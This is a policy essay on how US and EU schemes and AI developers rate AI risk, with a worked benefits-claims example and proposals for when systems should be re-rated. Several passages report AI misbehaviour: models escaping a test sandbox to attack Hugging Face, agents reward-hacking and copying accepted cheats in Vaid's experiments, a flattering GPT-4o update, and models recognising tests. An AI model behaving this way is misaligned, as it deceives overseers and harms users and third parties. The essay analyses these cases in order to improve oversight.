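The largest AI developers rate their own models by testing for dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the first of its two capability thresholds, "High," needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches the second, "Critical," also needs them during development, because it could be dangerous even inside the company.

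Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers in its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the company said in November 2026 that it had met this threshold.

These thresholds concern much larger harms than federal impact levels do. One expected death is enough for a high impact level, whereas OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model can therefore fall below all of OpenAI's thresholds and still be unsafe to put in charge of an ambulance service.

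Test results are more direct evidence of danger than training compute, but they are hard to interpret. If a model fails to break into a well-defended network, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have given it the right tools or enough time. Developers therefore sometimes have to decide whether they can rule out an ability they have not seen. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026).

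Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assessed whether its models met these thresholds. The article appeared on the blog of ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The reorganization does not prove that OpenAI has stopped making such assessments, but it illustrates how much the scheme depends on the company. Unlike a federal agency, which cannot abolish its inspector general, a developer can reorganize its evaluators and rewrite its thresholds.

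Governments can so far provide little of the missing oversight. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that most had reasonably well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

### Early government access to top models

The US government began checking some models itself in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the result is licensing in practice.

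The government's actions support that view. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Developers that saw Anthropic forced to withdraw its models may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

An ordinary licensing system publishes its criteria, so applicants know what they have to show. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell which models the government considers too dangerous, what evidence it uses, or whether it treats companies alike. Keeping some tests secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but that does not explain why the government could not publish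 the general rules for which models it reviews and what happens if one fails.

An early review has one major advantage over FedRAMP's review of GCC High, because the government can refuse or delay a model before agencies and businesses depend on it.

### A claims assistant under all four schemes

Suppose the disability benefits agency buys an AI assistant to help with claims. The assistant reads each application and its medical evidence, writes a summary, and recommends approving the claim, denying it or asking for more evidence. A human examiner makes the decision. The vendor built the assistant on a general-purpose model from a large developer.

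The schemes would treat the assistant as follows, if a European benefits agency used the same product:

| | Impact level | High-impact AI | EU AI Act | Developer's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the rating | Whole information system | One use of AI | AI system, plus the general-purpose model | General-purpose model |
| Main input | Harm from a security failure | Effect of the decision and the AI's part in it | Intended purpose; compute for the model | Tests of dangerous abilities |
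| Who rates | System owner and security staff | Agency officials | Provider | Developer |
| Who checks | Authorizing official, inspector general | Chief AI officer, independent reviewer if high-impact | National authorities; the Commission for models | Mostly the developer |
| What the top tiers require | More security controls | Testing, impact assessment, oversight, appeals | Risk management, documentation, oversight | Safeguards against misuse and theft |
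| Result for the assistant | Moderate | High-impact, unless examiners truly decide for themselves | High-risk | Depends on the model, not on the claims |

The security team rates the system moderate, the same rating it first gave the payment system. Adding the fraud unit's files would raise the rating to high without changing the danger to claimants.

Suppose the agency receives 120,000 valid claims a year. The assistant wrongly recommends denying 2 percent of them, or 2,400, and examiners catch three quarters of these mistakes, so the agency wrongly denies 600 people a year. These denials don't count toward the impact level, because no security failure has occurred. If an attacker had altered the model to make the same mistakes, the denials would count because they would result from a loss of integrity.

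OMB's policy covers this harm directly and presumes that such a use is high-impact. The agency could overcome the presumption if its examiners read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. An auditor could check whether they do by comparing the time a file takes to read with the number of claims each examiner decides. If a file takes 40 minutes to read, an examiner can read 12 in an eight-hour day. An examiner who decides 60 claims a day spends 8 minutes on each and is probably relying on the assistant.

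In Europe, the system would probably be high-risk even if the provider argued that summaries are only preparatory work, because the assistant evaluates claimants' health from their personal data, which looks like profiling. How carefully the examiners worked would not change that classification. If the underlying model exceeded the compute threshold, its developer would have separate duties regardless of what the benefits agency did.

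The developer's thresholds could conflict with the other ratings. A very capable model might read medical evidence accurately but need strong safeguards because it could help someone plan a cyberattack. A smaller model would fall below every threshold but might make more mistakes on claims. If the agency chose the smaller model because its developer had rated it less dangerous, more people could lose their benefits.

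A US manager could therefore learn that the system is only moderate-impact, that the developer's tests found no dangerous abilities, and that the agency has decided the use is not high-impact. Yet none of these ratings would require anyone to measure how often the assistant recommends denying a valid claim. Claimants could still appeal, but the agency might learn about the problem from their appeals instead of from a test before launch.

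## What changes in an AI system after it has been rated

A FIPS 199 rating can last for years because it depends mainly on the information a system holds, which usually changes slowly. An agency that pays disability benefits will probably still hold claims, medical evidence and bank details in three years. Its engineers may replace every server, but a leak of the medical evidence would do about as much harm as before. The rating goes out of date mostly when the agency adds a new type of information to the system, such as the fraud unit's files on informants.

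The harm an AI system can do also depends on its model's capabilities and on three factors outside the model, which Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish from capabilities in a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research. "Deployment context" is the use and its setting, "affordances" are the resources through which the system can affect the world, and "permissions" are its authority to use them. For example, an email account is an affordance, and the right to send messages without approval is a permission. Any of these can change while the list of information types stays the same.

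Some of these changes affect only the likelihood of a failure, which impact levels are designed to exclude. If a claims assistant gains the power to change bank details, the worst possible harm to those details stays the same, and the agency has already rated it. Other changes add harm that no information type covers. For example, a model that gains the ability to break into networks could damage a company whose data the agency has never held.

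### A new model behind an approved service

In April 2026, OpenAI received FedRAMP authorization at the moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and for its API, which lets agencies build the company's models into their own software. The models it offered agencies at the time included GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026). The company released the GPT-5.6 family to the public on July 9 and, under the existing authorization, to federal customers a day later, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. In late July, several of the new models became available to all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services.

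By the time that article appeared in early August, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced of the new models, had escaped a test environment along with other OpenAI models and autonomously attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told a conference on July 23 that if companies approached security that way, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace."

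For the test that led to the attack, OpenAI had reduced the models' normal refusals to help with cyberattacks, and it intended the environment to be isolated, according to the blog post *AI: the swarm is here*. The models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet, apparently while looking for the answers to a benchmark. The attack shows what the models can do when their refusals are weakened, but agencies presumably got the models with their normal refusals, so it doesn't show that a federal employee could start such an attack by asking.

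FedRAMP's current rules allow a provider to add a new model to an approved AI service without a new assessment. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), this is an "adaptive" change as long as it does not expose federal customer data to new services, and the provider must notify agencies within 10 business days after finishing it. A "transformative" change, such as a new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way (for example, by training on it), requires notice at least 30 business days before it starts. The distinction depends mostly on where the data goes, as expected in a system that starts from FIPS 199.

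A much more capable model could still count as transformative, because one of FedRAMP's tests is whether a change alters the service's risk profile. But the provider makes that judgment and wants to release the model. Under FedRAMP's draft guidance from May 2025, *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance*, providers were "solely responsible" for classifying their changes, and none of the examples mentioned AI. The 2026 rules were optional from July and do not bind existing services until 2027, so they may not have governed the release of GPT-5.6.

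The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6's abilities before its wide release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That review concerned whether OpenAI could release the models broadly, not whether any agency's rating still fit. FedRAMP requires providers to summarize new risks they identify from an adaptive change, so some test results could reach agencies that way, but only after the model was in use.

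An agency may not be able to keep using the model it tested. OpenAI's government API offers the latest model family but no legacy models, according to the company's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. An agency that tested a claims assistant on GPT-5.5 would therefore have to switch to a newer model once OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as a legacy model.

It is less clear how much the switch to GPT-5.6 mattered. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The margins of error overlap, so the two models may be about equally capable overall, and GPT-5.5 might have managed the same attack under the same conditions. The case is good evidence that a provider can replace a model without anyone rating the system again, but weak evidence that this replacement made agencies' systems more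 dangerous.

### More ability from the same model

An agency can also make a model more capable without replacing it. It can give the model better instructions, let it search documents or run code, or let it work longer on each answer. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has a maximum reasoning level and an "ultra mode" that delegates work to several agents. Someone can turn on either setting without adding any information to the system.

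OpenAI sells some of its models in a "Pro" version, which uses more computation on each answer. Epoch AI's scores give a rough idea of how much extra computation helps.

| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

The best score on the index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so 3 points equals about eleven weeks of progress. These differences are small compared with the margins of error, and the Pro versions may differ in other ways. An average over many benchmarks could also hide a much larger gain on one dangerous task.

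Instructions can greatly change an AI system's behavior, even when they add no ability. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems and told them not to cheat on the tests. In one group, 4 of 68 agents cheated. In another, the agents also read a sentence stating that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of 68 cheated. The first group worked in teams and the second worked alone, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated in an earlier experiment.

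An agency could easily add a sentence like that to its own instructions. For example, telling a claims assistant that "files that pass the completeness check go straight to payment" might lead it to fill in missing fields with guesses, even though the sentence seems like harmless background.

### An update that changes behavior

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. The company later acknowledged that it had not specifically tested for this before release.

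Suppose an update makes the benefits agency's claims assistant agree with whatever the examiner seems to think. Examiners leaning toward denial would no longer get a second opinion, so they would catch only half of the assistant's 2,400 mistaken denials a year instead of three quarters. The agency would wrongly deny 1,200 people a year instead of 600, even though the assistant's error rate and the information in the system have not changed.

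Updates can also change a model's ability while its name stays almost the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V4 Pro in April 2026 and a new version in August. Epoch AI scores the first at 149.2 and the second at 155.2, and the margins of error do not overlap. An agency inventory that listed only "DeepSeek V4 Pro" would not show which version the agency was running.

A model's behavior can also change while its score stays the same. Three versions of GPT-4o from 2024 all scored about 129 on the index. The index measures performance on benchmarks, so a change like the flattery probably wouldn't have affected the score.

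### Wider permissions and uses

The government version of ChatGPT started with fewer capabilities than the commercial one. The web version for agencies supports only Chat mode, and its search uses stored copies of web pages instead of the live web. But OpenAI lists "Work mode" as coming soon. Outside the government, ChatGPT Work can use apps, files and workflows that the user selects and connect to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6 After Government Greenlight, Announces 'ChatGPT Work'*.

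Connecting the tool to an agency's files might not add any new information types, since the agency already has the files. But a chatbot that misunderstands a request can only give a bad answer, while an agent with access to email might send a medical file to the wrong person. FedRAMP might treat such a feature as transformative if it handled federal data in a new way, so FedRAMP's data test can detect some cases where a tool gains wider permissions.

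An agency can also widen permissions itself. Suppose the benefits agency's assistant prepares 10,000 small payments a month and gets 50 wrong. A clerk who approves each payment catches 45 of these mistakes. If the agency drops the approval step to save time, wrong payments rise from 5 to 50 a month, even though the model and data have not changed.

Low prices encourage wider use. In September 2026, OpenAI and the General Services Administration announced a new agreement that waives a $15 monthly license fee per user and halves usage prices. OpenAI extended the offer to state, local and tribal governments, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. Amazon had added two GPT-5.6 models to its government cloud in August, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) promotes them for autonomous coding agents and advanced cybersecurity research.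 An office that first bought a model to draft emails can therefore use it for much riskier work at little extra cost.

Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into higher-stakes settings with broader permissions. They recommend asking whether each affordance is necessary and giving a system only the permissions its task requires. Agencies are already supposed to limit people's access in the same way, but VA's patient complaints system shows that they can get this wrong even with ordinary users.

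### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agencies may also run many AI agents that share their work, and these can fail in ways that a test of one agent would miss. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one incorrect visible test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions prohibited tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models that federal customers got in July.

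When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record showing their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison alone might reflect that some problems are easier to cheat on, so in later experiments Vaid planted a record and changed one feature at a time. Adding a single accepted cheat to the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

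Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Warnings from an honest agent in the team chat worked better if they came before the record labeled the cheat accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, compared with 82 percent if it was already labeled accepted.

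Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbors, without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Part of this gap may arise because problems that are easy to cheat on produce both more cheaters and more agents with cheating neighbors.

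These rates probably overstate the danger in everyday work. The agents could pass only by cheating, all the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in smaller experiments, 70 percent of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents who started with an empty record.

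Cheating has also spread among agents in a less controlled setting. Google DeepMind told 100 agents not to cheat, and 14 percent did anyway, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, so agents looking for good techniques found fraudulent ones. It can be hard to tell how much agents influence one another. In an incident involving OpenAI agents and a shared message board, the agents that found the board were probably already exploring ways to cheat, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

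Any scheme that rates one system at a time can underestimate the risk of running several copies together. Suppose an agency tests an agent alone, finds that it cheats 7 percent of the time, considers this tolerable, and then runs 16 copies as a team. If each copy independently has a 7 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69 percent. If an automatic check accepts one agent's cheat and 94 percent of the other 15 copy it, about 15 of the 16 end up cheating.

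The agents may also belong to different systems. Suppose the benefits agency's assistant exchanges files with an agent that a veterans' hospital runs. Both systems are moderate-impact, so the high-water mark for the two together is still moderate. The hospital then updates its agent, which starts marking incomplete records as complete, and the benefits assistant begins to do the same. The benefits agency has not changed its model, its permissions or its data, so its authorizing official has no change to review.

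### Forty-two points in three years

Federal authorizations traditionally last three years. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that pace, the best score would rise about 42 points during one authorization.

The trend is based on less than two years of data, up to June 2026, so a three-year figure is an extrapolation. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 126.2 when it came out in March 2023, and the best model in early March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 158.6. That is a rise of about 32 points in three years, even though the frontier rose only about 6 points a year in the first half of that period.

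An official who authorized a system that runs on GPT-5.5 in April 2026 could therefore be responsible for a model that scores about 200 by April 2029, if the trend continues and the provider keeps supplying models near the frontier. If the agency kept the old model, its system would not become more capable, but attackers could use newer models against it.

A gain in index points may not mean a proportional gain in harm, because Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that other quantities may not rise in proportion to the score. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, 42 points would mean 8.4 doublings, or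 tasks about 340 times as long.

Even that would measure a model's capability rather than the damage it could do. A gain of 42 points might make a claims assistant safer by helping it misread fewer medical files, but also make it much more dangerous to anyone who gives it free access to a network. A specialized model can also score low on the index yet be very capable in its own field, so an agency that watched only the index might miss a dangerous model. Testing each new model for the harms that matter to the agency would be more informative, although models may behave differently when they detect a test.

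### Ordinary software changes too

One could object that none of this is unique to AI. The State Department's network went through about 24,000 software changes in three years, and nobody thought the department should rate its systems again after each one. FedRAMP lets providers install routine patches and change firewall rules without formal notice. It puts a new AI model in the same class as a complicated operating system update or replacing one database with a similar one.

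This is a strong objection, because FIPS 199 has worked for two decades on systems that change constantly. Most software updates barely change the possible harm, since a new version of a database holds the same records. Some updates do change it, such as one that opens a private system to the public, but agencies already have rules for significant changes.

The main difference is how much people know about what has changed. Engineers who add a function to a payroll program usually know what they added because they designed it. AI developers discover many of a model's abilities by testing it after training, and they can miss some. General-purpose models can also improve at several unrelated things at once. A new model might get better at both calculating taxes and breaking into networks, whereas improving a payroll program's tax calculations does not make it better at breaking into networks.

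The objection is therefore mostly right about narrow AI. If an agency trains a model to predict when equipment will fail, keeps the same version and gives it no power to act, a rating based on information should last about as long as it would for other software. The objection is much less convincing for general-purpose models from an outside supplier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 between December 2025 and July 2026, so an agency that always used the latest of these would have changed models three times.

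## When and how to re-rate an AI system

At the recent pace, an agency that re-rated its AI system after every new OpenAI model would do so about every ten weeks. If it waited for a three-year authorization to expire, it might run about 15 models on one rating. Most rules for re-rating fall between these extremes and use four kinds of trigger: a date, a listed change, a measurement or an incident.

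### Waiting for a date

A fixed date is the easiest re-rating trigger to enforce because nobody has to judge whether a change was important. NIST's three-year limit for revisiting impact levels is an example. A scheduled review can also catch slow changes that nobody thought to list as triggers, such as examiners who gradually stop reading the files.

The main drawback of scheduled reviews is that a change can go unexamined until the next one. Like a security weakness that appears between scans, a change that comes at a random time waits half the interval on average, which is 18 months under a three-year cycle and 45 days under a 90-day one. Suppose an update makes the benefits agency's claims assistant wrongly close 100 valid claims a month, and nobody notices before the next review. On average, 1,800 people would lose their benefits under the three-year cycle and 150 under the 90-day one.

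More frequent reviews cost more, so the best interval depends on how often the system changes and how much harm an unreviewed change does. Let c be the cost of a review, λ the number of changes a year, and h the expected yearly loss from each change that nobody has reviewed. With an interval of T years, the agency spends c/T a year on reviews. At a typical moment λT/2 changes are waiting, so it also loses λhT/2 a year. The total is lowest when

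T = √(2c / λh)

Suppose a review costs $40,000, the system changes five times a year, and each unreviewed change costs $64,000 a year. The best interval between reviews is then six months.

| Interval | Reviews per year | Losses per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $13,000 | $480,000 | $493,000 |
| 6 months | $80,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| 3 months | $160,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |

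Because of the square root, an agency whose models start to change four times as often should halve the interval between reviews, not quarter it. The formula assumes that each review finds and fixes any problems, so it overstates the value of reviews that consist mostly of paperwork.

People can also plan around a scheduled review date. An owner who makes a risky change the day after a review has three years until the next one, and an agency can postpone the review, as OPM did when it extended its expiring authorizations.

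AI developers' reports have a similar weakness. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The report it published on August 14, 2026 covered only the period up to July 15. A developer could make such a report look better by finishing its most worrying model just after the cutoff. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this.

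### Changes on a list

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the rules, after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider described in advance do not count.

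The Act also covers customers. An office that buys an AI tool for a harmless purpose and then uses it for a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. Federal practice is similar, and Carroll notes that an agency needs a separate authorization to use the same software for a different mission.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a company that modifies another developer's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This is a clear test for retraining, but it misses changes that require no training compute, such as giving a model access to a payment system.

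The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further in approving changes ahead of time. Since December 2022 the law has expressly allowed it to authorize a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. For software that uses AI, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

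Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it on scans from new hospitals. The plan could require each version to find at least 92 percent of the strokes in a test set. If the plan instead only compared each version with the one before and allowed a drop of half a point, the detection rate could fall by five points over ten updates. The test set also needs to be large enough to reveal small drops. With 300 strokes, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the manufacturer could easily miss a real drop of one point.

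A benefits agency could write a similar plan for its claims assistant, under which it accepts any new model that does well enough on 1,000 old claims with known answers. This would avoid many reviews. But a plan covers only what its writers can predict, and testing on those claims would not show that a new model had become good at breaking into networks. Such plans therefore suit narrow AI better than general-purpose models.

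Companies also have an incentive to word any list of permitted changes vaguely, since a plan that permits "performance improvements" permits almost anything. The FDA can refuse such a plan before the product is on sale, when the manufacturer most wants its approval. FedRAMP's rules give the provider more discretion, letting it decide for itself whether a new AI model is an adaptive or a transformative change.

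### Measurements

Measurements can catch changes that are missing from a list of triggering events and that fall between scheduled reviews. AI developers first tied retesting to computing power. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment once a model's "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a finished model. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to retest after a sixfold increase and after every three months of such improvements.

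OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as its own GPT-6 Astra, under the policy in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model can pick up bad habits long before release. Naming a reference model is practical because the rule automatically covers its stronger successors. But somebody still has to decide whether a smaller, specialized model is "as capable", and the rule does not cover models just below that level of capability.

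OpenAI would also move some checks earlier. It argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for this.

By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

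A developer that wants a low rating can also choose tests that its model does badly on, or give the model too little time and too few tools. The choice of measure can matter even when everyone is honest, as it did when Anthropic tried to estimate how much AI was accelerating its research.

### Anthropic rates its own acceleration

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there are two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

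Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling each researcher's output. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Researchers may still have to wait for computing power to run experiments, and many experiments lead nowhere.

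In its public August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated that the private figures implied 1.97 and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

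Anthropic's public statement was true but misleading, because the measurement was far too imprecise to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's estimate for October was about 2, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. If the earlier figure was about as uncertain, the chance that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold was not far below half. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

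On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of one model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying that it did not believe the model had met the threshold but that this was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy applies if the company either observes or expects the doubling.

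### Can a company rate itself?

The August report illustrates a risk of self-rating, although nobody has shown that Anthropic reached the wrong verdict. When the result was borderline, the company published the more reassuring description. Its February report, which relied partly on a staff survey, was an earlier example. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since.

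METR could find these problems because Anthropic gave it unusual access. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR's staff saw internal data and interviewed employees. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to the Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This arrangement is better than FedRAMP's, in which the cloud company pays its assessor.

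But Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up, which is a serious reason for anyone worried about the speed of AI research. METR got much of the information it needed but could not show it to anyone else, whereas the reviewers of GCC High could not get the information they needed. Anthropic also had the right to veto Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate review of its August report, but made no redactions to it.

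There is a strong argument for rating an AI system ahead of the evidence, because by the time benchmarks show that research has sped up, the research has already happened. Anthropic acknowledged in its filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Federal agencies also rate in advance, since teams using FIPS 199 assess what harm could be expected before any occurs.

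The drawback is that a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. A company could also announce a threshold early to impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. Nothing suggests that this was the motive, and METR's findings make the decision look reasonable. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

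The obligations that follow from declaring a threshold met also matter. Anthropic must pursue goals from its safety roadmap, such as recording all critical AI development and using AI to look for insider threats. GovAI points out that the company calls these goals "no hard commitments". The system owners at the FAA who appealed against a high rating faced hundreds of required controls. Anthropic's decision therefore shows that a company will rate itself strictly when doing so requires little of it, but we can't infer that it would do the same if the threshold stopped it from training its next model.

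### Incidents

An incident can expose a problem that every planned review has missed. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on about 133 million contractor conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not identify the gap. After finding it, Anthropic retroactively worsened its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

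By the time an incident prompts a re-rating, someone may already have been harmed. A lack of incidents is also weak evidence of safety. If an AI assistant closes 1,000 claims without a known mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent (3 / 1,000, a standard rule of thumb for 95 percent confidence). At that rate, an assistant that closes 5,000 claims a month would wrongly close about 15 of them.

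If an incident leads to a burdensome review, people have a reason not to look for incidents, or to call them something else. OpenAI has a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. In September 2026, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on behavior from the previous six months. Outsiders cannot tell from six reports whether such behavior is rare or OpenAI found only some of it. A better trigger for re-rating would count near misses as well as harm, and would not penalize the team that reports either.

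### What an agency can monitor, and with whom

Measurements and incidents can trigger a re-rating only if somebody is monitoring the system. NIST's AI center held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the literature on how organizations monitor AI after deployment. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), collects gaps, barriers and open questions, along with practitioners' repeated calls for guidance. It does not give agencies a monitoring method they could adopt.

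The report has six categories of monitoring, which the news brief *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists. The benefits agency could apply them like this:

| Category | What the agency could track |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Share of recommendations that are wrong |
| Operations | Outages and slow answers |
| Human factors | Minutes an examiner spends on each file |
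| Security | Attempts to plant instructions in claimants' documents |
| Compliance | Whether every denial explains how to appeal |
| Large-scale impacts | Sudden shifts in denial rates between regions |

Software can collect most of these figures. The first is the most important. It is also the hardest to collect, because someone has to read a claim to know whether the recommendation was right.

Agencies may not have those people. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. He would instead let AI agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection,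 argued for keeping humans in the loop. The National Nuclear Security Administration uses only specific models whose output it can trust.

Rojas's conditions are sensible for security, but network monitoring that can detect an agent connecting to the wrong server cannot detect it wrongly denying a claim.

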